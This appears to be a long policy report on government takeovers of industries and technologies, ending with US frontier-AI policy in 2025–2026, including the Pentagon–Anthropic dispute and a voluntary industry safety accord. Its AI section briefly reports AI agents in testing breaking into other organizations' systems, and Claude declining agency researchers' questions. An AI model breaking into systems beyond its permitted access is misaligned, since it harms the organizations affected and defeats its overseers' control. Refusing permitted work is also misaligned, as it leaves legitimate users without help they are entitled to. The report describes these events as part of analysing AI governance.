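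Some officials depended on the people they were supposed to control. Fredrickson admits that he had barely heard of restriction enzymes, the basic tools of the new genetics, when he took over the problem in 1975. Lack of expertise is a weaker explanation for the NSA's failure, since the agency employed some of the world's best cryptographers. But its reviewers approved the federal grant that Ronald Rivest later used to help develop RSA, a cipher that went on to protect much of the internet, because they did not see what his vague proposal might lead to. The agency's bigger problem was that ideas spread easily. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, Vermeer (2024) argues that governments find it far harder to control things that aren't physical.

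The researchers could also resist, with support from universities, lawyers and sympathetic newspapers. The cryptographers could present any restriction as an attack on free speech. Frank Whittle's partners at Power Jets, by contrast, had depended on the state for nearly all their money and had almost no success opposing it.

Milder controls also made a takeover seem unnecessary. The NIH guidelines gave members of Congress who were losing interest a reason to drop the issue. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund the research of Leonard Adleman, another inventor of RSA, in place of the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. He refused because he feared the NSA would classify his results. The foundation funded him after all, but required him to report any sensitive findings and wait up to 60 days for a review. This gave the government some influence over publication without a new law, and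 although that influence was weak, it seemed to be enough in the early 1980s.

These reasons are hard to separate because they all pushed in the same direction. The fears also proved exaggerated. No epidemic came out of the DNA experiments, and Inman said that foreign governments took up the new ciphers more slowly than he had expected. If either danger had become obvious, officials might have returned with stronger proposals, so these cases don't show that a government would keep leaving a proven danger alone.

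### Focusing events

There was no focusing event here, which is political scientists' term for an event, such as a plane crash or an epidemic, that makes a problem hard to ignore. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that governments make big changes when people recognize a problem, somebody has a worked-out proposal, and the political mood is favorable, all at the same time. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. A focusing event can open a policy window, which usually closes quickly.

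Thomas Birkland tested part of this idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, concentrates its damage in one place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. The definition doesn't depend on whether a government acted, so researchers can also count disasters that led to no new laws, which could prove the theory wrong. Birkland found that events had more effect where organized groups were ready to use them. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed a law the following year.

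A government can take over a technology without a disaster or other event that draws wide public attention. The Dutch minister acted against Nexperia after an American rule change that most people had never heard of. Legislation on recombinant DNA also became possible without a disaster. By early 1977, citizens were worried, bills were written and sponsors were willing. But the opportunity passed within about 18 months, and an accident in that time might well have led to a bill's passage.

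A disaster doesn't guarantee government control of a technology. Two days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law requiring encryption products to give the government access. He dropped the idea within weeks. Congress quickly granted other surveillance powers, but by then online shops and banks depended on strong encryption, and the industry that opposed Gregg was much larger than it had been in 1978.

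### Leung's model of bargaining over technology

Leung's thesis explains why a state's position changes as a technology matures. It deals with technologies that have many uses, great economic value and importance for national security. In her model the state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from risk, firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue research. These goals stay the same. What changes is what each side can offer or withhold, mainly research money, the ability to innovate and the power to make laws. Public concern also limits what the state and firms can do. She divides a technology's life into three phases:

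1. Emergence and promise. The government pays for most of the research, because the results are too uncertain for private investors.
2. Commercialization and proliferation. Private money takes over, firms become the main innovators, and other countries catch up. The state starts to worry about who else is getting the technology.
3. Consolidation and contestation. A few firms dominate, and the state tries to restrain them. Typically a failure or misuse that alarms the public starts this phase.

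By the third phase, the state has more reason to make laws but is less able to do the work itself. If she is right, a state that waits for a disaster will be more willing to take control but more dependent on the firms it wants to control, so it would probably prefer rules, contracts and export limits to a takeover.

In aerospace, Leung's first case, the government was the companies' biggest customer and they rarely fought it. The exception was satellite exports. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed, and investigators later accused Loral and its rival Hughes of helping China improve its rockets. In 1998 Congress put satellites back under arms-export rules, and Leung writes that the two companies submitted quietly. In biotechnology, researchers largely wrote their own rules in the first phase. In the second, the state helped companies grow,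 for instance by letting universities patent inventions made with federal money.

Across her cases, Leung finds that as a technology matures, the state tries to stop firms and researchers from passing it to foreign rivals. Cryptography is the clearest example. She dates its contested phase from 1991, so it includes the Clipper chip and the fight over exports. But the main disputes with researchers came more than ten years earlier, when there was hardly a commercial market, so the state wanted control of cryptography sooner than her phases suggest.

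The model's fit with its cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leung used the cases partly to refine the model and all three come from the United States. None ended in a takeover, and she didn't include fission, which came under full government control. Her model is therefore better at explaining why a state would hold back than why it would take over.

### The French gunpowder monopoly

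France kept gunpowder under state control for centuries. Its kings claimed control of saltpeter, the main ingredient, during the wars of the sixteenth century, and later leased gunpowder production to private financiers. In 1775, while France was at peace, the finance minister Turgot canceled the lease and gave the work to a royal agency whose managers included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. The revolutionary government confirmed the monopoly by law in 1797, and it lasted until 1970, when France had to bring its market into line with European trade rules.

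The gunpowder monopoly is an exception to the claim that states rarely take control before a disaster, although war played a part. French kings had first claimed saltpeter in wartime, and Turgot complained that the financiers had supplied too little powder in the Seven Years' War, which had ended twelve years earlier. The French state also didn't face most of the obstacles that stopped American officials in the 1970s. Nobody doubted that gunpowder was dangerous or that an army needed it. The state was a major customer and already had the legal right to control production, and the financiers held their business only by its permission.

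War then led the French government to loosen its monopoly on explosives. In 1870, while fighting Prussia, it needed them badly enough to let Alfred Nobel's business partner build a private dynamite factory at Paulilles, near the Spanish border. In 1875 the National Assembly allowed private companies to make dynamite if they had a license and paid a tax.

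## What the US government has done about frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had not taken over any frontier AI company. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still owned the leading American models and decided when to release them. But officials had spent much of the year trying to influence the industry. Their attempts differed in what triggered them, which legal powers they used and how much control the government had kept.

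### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began supplying American defense and intelligence agencies in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract, and couldn't see directly how the military used the model.

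In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that current models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without a human, and that he had offered to help the department improve them. He objected to domestic surveillance on the grounds that the law hadn't caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and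 AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, saw the restrictions as a military problem. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC in November that the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they can't use for weapons development or battlefield management puts the supply chain at risk. The court's account, which the government did not dispute, lists two restrictions, and they are narrower than the ones Michael described.

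Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from the department and its contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

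The threat to use the Defense Production Act is the closest the government is known to have come to taking a decision away from a frontier AI company by legal force. It might have failed, because federal rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were such terms. Even if officials had won, they would have gained control only over how the military used Claude, whereas Smith & Wesson lost practically every operating decision when the War Department seized it in 1918.

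Officials excluded Anthropic instead. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The formal letter arrived on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted it more narrowly, as covering only the use of Claude directly in the department's contracts.

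During the world wars, the government needed what companies made, so it seized the plants of those that refused its terms. Hegseth, by contrast, told Amodei that he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, so he could drop Anthropic. But his department required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran.

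### Two rulings on the same facts

The department had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Anthropic sued in both on March 9 and has so far won one case and lost the other.

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
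| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the department, by 2 to 1 |
| Why officials acted | To punish the company for criticizing them | Because the company refused a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Not harmless | Harmless |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, rehearing request pending |

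In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the ban was unlawful retaliation for speech. She found that the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, and officials based that distrust on the company's criticism of them in the press. Lin also noted that the department kept negotiating a contract after the ban, and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities.

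The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The war with Iran helped the government in court, but it did not cause the dispute, which began months earlier over a contract.

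In September the majority held that a supplier could pose a risk without meaning any harm. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even though the company can't reach the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on two pieces of evidence. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the other one, required malicious intent.

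A commander has good reason to worry that a model might refuse a request mid-operation, but the evidence that Claude would do so is thin. The refusals apparently happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, not the national security version. OpenAI also says that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's clauses may work differently in practice, but such limits can't fully explain why the department treats Anthropic as a risk but not OpenAI.

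The dispute is over whether the department can keep its contractors from using an AI supplier it has rejected, not whether it can choose its own. Anthropic's petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, argues that the D.C. Circuit turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". If the ruling stands, the department has authority from Congress for what it did, which Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills.

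On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

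Anthropic told the court that the exclusion could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the market valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19. Michael said the next day that he still considered the company a supply-chain risk.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The National Security Agency already ran a voluntary program for testing models under an executive order of June 2. The government's main response to the incidents was also voluntary.

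On September 29 Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, have an independent committee oversee those teams, and work with independent auditors, according to iDNES.cz, a Czech news site. Trump called the accord morally binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

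On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The Force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it won't tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). If the 120-day clock in Stan's title started with the charter, it will run out in mid-February 2027.

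The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence task force in an October 13 memo and announced it on November 5. According to National Law Review, the task force will coordinate the department's AI investigations and lawsuits, set enforcement priorities, write guidance on prosecutions and deal with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may have to notify it before opening an AI investigation or filing charges, which could slow them down. The memo is aimed at foreign governments, criminal organizations and companies that break the law, and also calls for advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memo gives the government no new power over how companies build their models.

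On December 3 administration officials met the signatories again and agreed on dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- **By December 31, 2026,** each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
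- **By January 31, 2027,** each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

The companies will hire their own auditors, and the committees will consist of their own directors. The deadlines are promises, so a company that misses one does not break the law. The National Institutes of Health could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored its DNA guidelines, but the government's leverage over AI companies is less formal. After what happened to Anthropic in February, a company might reasonably fear losing federal business if it left the accord, so the promises may be harder to abandon than their wording suggests.

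At the December meeting, officials also tried to calm fears about encryption. They and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

### Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, on November 12 after reports of extramarital affairs. Days later the board said it didn't plan to bring him back, but on November 23 it voted unanimously to reinstate him. Independent directors have been investigating a foreign intelligence effort that targeted him.

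The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage on the board over the preceding weekend. One of the Post's three anonymous sources, an administration official, said the government could use the act to force more of Nvidia's production into military projects, according to a summary of the report by the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy. That could have limited Nvidia's profits. It was unclear from the report whether the idea had reached Trump or Nvidia. An unnamed Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened", according to the Hindustan Times article *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*.

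Bill Greenwalt, who studies the Defense Production Act at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the act's text doesn't allow the reported idea of tying Nvidia up in government contracts. He thought export controls would have put more pressure on the company. Peter Harrell, a lawyer at Georgetown University, said the administration was less interested in writing rules than in "getting five companies in a room and kind of telling them what to do".

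The act probably made little difference to the outcome. Nvidia's share price was falling, Trump says he spoke to the board, and Vice President JD Vance assured it that the administration didn't think Huang had committed a crime, according to the Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*. A person familiar with the board's thinking said it hadn't seen the talks as a threat. The episode still differs from earlier cases. The Army returned Air Associates in 1941 only after the board had replaced the company's president, and the government changed AIG's chief executive as part of a rescue. At Nvidia, officials helped decide who would run a healthy company without seizing it, lending it money or buying shares.

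The new Congress may take this up. Elizabeth Warren, who will chair the Senate Banking Committee, called Huang's return "reckless" and said he and the board owed Congress answers. Huang is due to testify before the committee in December. The committee also handles renewals of the Defense Production Act, most of which expires on December 11, so Warren will have a say in how broadly presidents can use it. A bill before the Senate deals with how large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon report incidents.

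### Stakes, vetoes and public ownership

Trump has also talked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. His Intel deal would be hard to repeat with either company, because officials paid for the Intel shares with $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. At a valuation of almost $2 trillion, 10 percent of Anthropic would cost nearly $200 billion. Either Congress would have to provide the money or the company would have to give the shares away. If the terms resembled Intel's, the government would gain very little control.

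On November 30, Amodei called for the state to have the power to block models. This would cost the government far less than buying shares and give it much more control, because whether to release a model is one of an AI company's most important decisions. It would resemble the licensing of private nuclear reactors after 1954. This is consistent with Amodei's refusal in February, when he objected to officials deciding how they could use Claude, not to their stopping a dangerous release. However, a company with Anthropic's resources could cope with licensing more easily than a small competitor.

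OpenAI has also supported binding rules, telling California's governor in October that it backed mandatory "effective shutdown controls" and yearly independent audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant. Some of the legal pressure on the companies comes from the states. On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices.

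Some advocates of public control want governments to build alternatives rather than take over the AI companies. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) for public AI, meaning models that public bodies develop and run alongside the commercial ones. By contrast, Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy at the free-market R Street Institute, has long argued that innovators shouldn't need the government's permission in advance.

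Opponents of nationalization can cite the Anthropic dispute because, if the government had owned Claude, no outside company could have refused to let it use the model for mass surveillance. Supporters can reply that nobody elected Amodei, and that a private company was setting limits on what the armed forces could lawfully do. The two sides disagree largely about whom to trust to decide how the government uses AI. Nationalization would give more of that power to the officials whose demands started the dispute, so its supporters would need to explain what would restrain those officials.

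## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Private owners ran the British telegraphs in 1869, the American railroads in 1917 and the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, and each time a government took the main decisions away from them. The table compares 24 takeovers, or groups of similar ones, on the same five questions. It lists wartime takeovers first, then those in other emergencies, those under rearmament or rivalry, and those in calm periods.

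| Takeover | Who held it | What set it off | Legal power | How long | What the state kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways and coal, 1914–17 | Companies | War | 1871 act, wartime regulations | Until 1921 | No property, but it merged the railways |
| US radio, 1917 | Companies, amateurs | War | Radio Act of 1912 | 3 years | Influence over the founding of RCA |
| German-owned firms in the US, both world wars | Foreign parents | War | Trading with the Enemy Act | Median 7 years in the second war | Money from the sales |
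| US railroads, 1917 | Companies | War: congestion | 1916 Army act | 26 months | A stronger regulator |
| US telephones and telegraphs, 1918 | Companies | War: threatened strike | 1918 resolution | 12 months | No new power |
| British railways and coal, 1939–42 | Companies | War | Wartime regulations | Until nationalized | Everything |
| About 60 US seizures, 1941–46 | Companies | War: mostly strikes | Mainly acts of 1940 and 1943 | Mostly weeks or months | Almost nothing |
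| Fission, 1942–46 | Universities, patent holders | War, then the bomb | Contracts, then the 1946 act | Reactors until 1954, weapons still | Weapons, secrets, licensing |
| Short Brothers, 1943 | Shareholders | War: slow production | Defence Regulation 78 | 46 years | Ownership until 1989 |
| Power Jets, 1944 | Shareholders | War: public money in a private firm | Purchase under threat | Closed in 1948 | A research institute |
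| US steel mills, 1952 | Companies | War: threatened strike | None the Supreme Court accepted | 8 weeks | Nothing |
| Northern Rock and RBS, 2008 | Shareholders | Emergency: bank failures | 2008 act, share purchase | 4 and 16 years | Power over failing banks |
| AIG, 2008 | Shareholders | Emergency: near bankruptcy | Federal Reserve lending | 4 years | Power to wind up failing firms |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Shareholders | Emergency: mortgage losses | 2008 housing act | 18 years so far | Full control |
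| Spanish private hospitals, 2020 | Companies | Emergency: pandemic | State of alarm | 3 months | Nothing |
| Gazprom Germania and Uniper, 2022 | Gazprom, Fortum | Emergency: gas cutoff | Trade law, purchase | 4 years so far | Ownership |
| British Steel, 2025 | Jingye | Emergency: furnaces running out | Act passed in a day | Over a year so far | Ownership since 2026 |
| Junkers, 1933 | Founder | Rearmament | Threat of prison | Until 1945 | Patents and factories |
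| French aircraft makers, 1936 | Companies | Rearmament and an election | 1936 act | Decades | Majority ownership |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Wingtech | Rivalry with China | 1952 act | 7 weeks | No direct control, but a court still bars the owner |
| British telegraphs, 1870 | Companies | Calm: Post Office campaign | Acts of Parliament | Over a century | Ownership and a monopoly |
| British telephones, 1912 | One company | Calm: license expired | 1905 agreement | 72 years | Ownership until 1984 |
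| British industries, 1946–49 | Companies, councils | Calm: 1945 election | Acts of Parliament | 34 to 48 years | A few special rights after the sales |
| British passenger trains, from 2025 | Private operators | Calm: 2024 election | 2024 act | Continuing | The services |

Of the 24 cases, 11 came in war and six in another emergency. Together these make up about 71 percent, which supports the claim that takeovers cluster in emergencies. Three more came under rearmament or rivalry, and four in calm. The evidence is much stronger for the United States than for Britain, since all nine American cases come from a war or a financial crisis and all four calm ones are British. A British government with a majority can pass a nationalization act in any year, whereas most of the powers an American president could use apply only in an emergency.

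The count also depends on how takeovers are grouped. The table puts about 60 American seizures in one row and five British industries in another. Counting every seizure separately would make war look like by far the most common trigger, but the British purchases involved far more workers for far longer. The table also omits some peacetime cases. Peacock and Wiseman point out that Britain nationalized broadcasting and overseas airlines between the wars, when both were young industries.

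### What war needed in addition

No president has seized an industry over a strike since 1952, although the United States has since fought in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Even total war left most owners in place. According to *Government and Industry*, a chapter in Britain's official war history, the government became the war industries' only customer, main supplier of materials and eventually main source of new capital, but British industry kept most of its private character.

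When governments did take over, they usually had a more specific problem than the war itself, and that problem predicts how long the takeover lasted better than the war does. Strikes could be settled, so most American plants seized over them went back to their owners within months. Failed coordination took longer to fix, and Washington returned the railroads only after Congress had given their regulator more power. A failing company has to recover or find a buyer, which took four years at AIG and 16 at Royal Bank of Scotland. The secrecy around the atomic bomb had no natural end, and the government has kept the weapons. When officials distrusted owners, they seldom gave the business back to them. Merck's former American owners recovered it only by cutting their ties to the German parent.

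The claim about release is best supported where the state took control without ownership. In eight of the 12 rows that started that way, the state gave up control within about seven years, if Nexperia counts. In three others (British railways and coal in the Second World War, Gazprom Germania, and British Steel), the state became the owner. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are still in conservatorship. Among the purchases made in calm periods that have ended, the shortest lasted 34 years, and a state that buys a company in peacetime seldom intends to return it.

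### The ratchet effect and the displacement effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a book about the growth of American government, Higgs divides a ratchet episode into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion, a plateau, retrenchment, and normal growth again. Suppose a government of size 100 grows by 2 percent a year. Without a crisis, it would reach about 108 after four years. With one, it might jump to 180 and then fall back to 120 over the same period. The remaining gap of 12 counts as a ratchet only if it lasts more than a few years.

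Higgs measures a government's size by the range of decisions it makes as well as by how much it spends. Hiring soldiers at market wages increases a government's spending, but drafting them also increases its power over people's lives. He argues that governments turn to commands in a crisis partly because commands hide costs. Taxpayers can read a tax bill, but few can work out what a company lost by selling steel at a fixed price. After the crisis, agencies and the businesses that profit from them resist cuts, but Higgs gives more weight to a change in beliefs, as people who have lived with wider government powers come to regard them as normal.

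The idea that hidden costs help a takeover last fits the American cases fairly well. The railroads' losses and the higher telephone rates were public, and both industries went back to their owners. The Manhattan Project spent its money in secret, and Congress kept fission under government control, though Hiroshima surely influenced that decision more than the secrecy did.

FEE's *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999) gives evidence for the ratchet in spending and law. Federal spending was under 2 percent of national product in 1914, 10 percent in 1939 and 15 percent in 1949. By the end of 1920 the government had closed the agencies that ran food, fuel and war production, but it kept the Trading with the Enemy Act and the Espionage Act. It later modeled its response to the Great Depression on the wartime measures. The Depression explains much of the rise in spending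 by 1939, so the figures fit a theory about crises better than one about war alone.

Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, find that government spending rose from 9 percent of national product in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955, mostly in jumps around the two world wars. The jumps remain after they exclude war debts, pensions and defense. Their explanation, the displacement effect, assumes that governments like to spend, voters dislike taxes, and ideas about a tolerable tax burden change little in ordinary years. A major war makes people accept taxes they would have refused before, and they keep accepting them afterwards. War also reveals problems, such as poor health or housing, that officials then feel obliged to address. Peacock and Wiseman call this the inspection effect.

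*The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income* (Peacock and Wiseman 1961) also gives evidence that wartime increases in government spending do not automatically last. Spending was about 11 percent of national income before the wars with Napoleon, 29 percent in 1814, and 11 percent again by 1841. The governments of the time wanted to spend as little as possible and worked to reverse the wartime increase. So the state's expanded role lasts after a crisis only if politicians want to keep it, as Labour did with coal in 1945 and Lloyd George's government did not in 1921.

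Economists have tested both theories mostly on spending, with mixed results:

- Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, looks at American federal spending since 1800. Allowing for war costs and for the way each year's figure depends on the last, he can clearly identify only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression.
- *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US* finds no lasting rise in civilian spending around the First World War, but does find one around the Second. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right.
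- Econlib's *Government Spending* objects that Peacock and Wiseman's theory can't explain why American spending was stable for so long before 1929, or why it has grown steadily since 1953.
- O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, study wars around the world between 1965 and 2010. They find that wars permanently widened regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government.

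O'Reilly and Powell's result matters most for takeovers, because a takeover changes who makes decisions and may barely affect the budget. It also supports Higgs's complaint, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that spending figures don't capture government's scope and power. But power is much harder to measure than money, so a determined supporter of the ratchet theory could find a ratchet after almost any crisis.

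More recent work deals with crises that don't end. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, introduce a paper in which Christopher Coyne and Hall argue that Nazi Germany and then a nuclear-armed Soviet Union formed one compounded crisis that drove the American nuclear weapons program. This helps explain why Congress kept the weapons after 1945, but it fits less well with the release of civilian reactors in 1954, at the height of the Cold War. In another paper, Yonk and Alec Stamm argue that every expansion of government by the United States or China becomes a crisis for the other, which makes it harder for either to retreat. At Nexperia, however, Chinese retaliation made the Dutch minister back down within weeks.

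### What states kept

State ownership was the most visible part of a takeover and often the easiest to give up, because a government could sell what it owned. Britain sold Short Brothers, the mines and the telephones once ministers wanted to. Rules lasted longer in most cases, such as the federal oversight of American railroads after 1920, some of which Congress later repealed, and the British power over failing banks.

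Secrecy was even harder to end than control of factories, because outsiders can hardly campaign for information they don't know exists, as an owner can for the return of a factory. The 1946 rule on nuclear data stayed in force after the monopoly on reactors ended, and patent secrecy orders could run for decades without review.

Governments also kept habits of regulation, such as Washington's new preference for railroad mergers and uniform telephone rates of the kind Burleson had introduced.

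It is easy to overlook that emergency laws can remain after a takeover ends. Wilson and Roosevelt both used the Army act of 1916, and the German and Dutch governments both relied on laws that were decades old. Leaving such a law in place can make a state's next takeover easier, even if the state has returned all the property.

### A base rate from 27.5 innovations

A 2024 study tried to quantify the relationship between war and government control. Its purpose was to find a base rate, or past frequency, to help forecast whether the US government will control the first AI with broadly human abilities. The study uses a list of 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023, compiled by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways. An innovation counts as government-controlled if the government could make at least half of the important decisions just before it first succeeded, and the study splits credit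 for shared projects.

By this test the government controlled 7.7 innovations, or 28 percent. The share was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War (5.37 of 15.5) and 19 percent in peacetime (2.33 of 12). Wartime control thus looks 1.8 times as common, but the sample is tiny. The standard error measures how much a gap like this would vary by chance:

gap = 0.346 − 0.194 = 0.152

standard error = √(0.346 × 0.654 / 15.5 + 0.194 × 0.806 / 12) ≈ 0.166

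The gap is about 0.9 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as real. At the same rates, it would take roughly 130 innovations to reach two. The study's author presents the figures as exploratory and notes that the split mostly compares the years from 1914 to the end of the Cold War with all other years, so something besides war could explain the gap. Cost could be one factor, since the government controlled 38 percent of the innovations that cost the equivalent of a billion dollars or more and 24 percent of the rest.

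A reader also objected that the airplane was labeled as having no government control, even though Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman had worked for the government in the Second World War. The author replied that the label referred to the Wright brothers, who had no government ties when they invented the airplane. The reader answered that by this logic AI could never count as government-controlled, because academics invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement.

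Counting the airplane as free of government control is right if the question is who invented it, and the wartime manufacturers kept control of their companies while working for the government anyway. The reader's better objection is that decoding the human genome was also counted as free of government control, although the government had started the project and paid for much of it. Counting the genome as fully government-controlled would raise the peacetime share to 28 percent and cut the gap with wartime by more than half. Counting the airplane that way too would raise it to 36 percent, slightly above the wartime figure. Because relabeling two cases would reverse the result, it is weak evidence in either direction.

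The study classifies technologies by who developed them, not by who took them over. The atomic bomb counts as government-controlled, though the government took it from hardly anyone in private business. An invention that a company made and the state seized ten years later would count as private. So even a much larger sample of this kind could only show whether governments develop more technology in wartime, not whether they take over more of it.

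### The seizures that never happened

A list of takeovers can show how many happened in wartime, but not how likely a takeover is once a war begins. Estimating that likelihood also requires counting the firms that governments considered taking over but left alone, and most of those decisions left few records. The seizure of Montgomery Ward produced a famous photograph of soldiers carrying out Sewell Avery, but Sir Stafford Cripps's refusal to nationalize the British aircraft industry appears in the parliamentary record only as a two-word answer to a member's question. The Pentagon's reported talk of using emergency powers on Nvidia's board became public through anonymous sources, and an official denied it.

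Where a rough count is possible, takeovers are rare even in war. Britain nationalized three companies during the Second World War, while Cripps's ministry alone was directing about 15,000. On those figures, fewer than one firm in 5,000 was nationalized, although nearly all lost some freedom to decide what to make.

People also tend to forget peacetime takeovers. Few remember the purchase of the British telegraphs, and even fewer remember the many towns that took over private gas and water companies. Leaving out such cases makes takeovers look more closely tied to war than they were. Writers with opposite politics add to this impression. Hanna collected American takeovers to show that public ownership is a national tradition, while FEE lists some of the same ones as a warning. Both had reason to choose dramatic examples.

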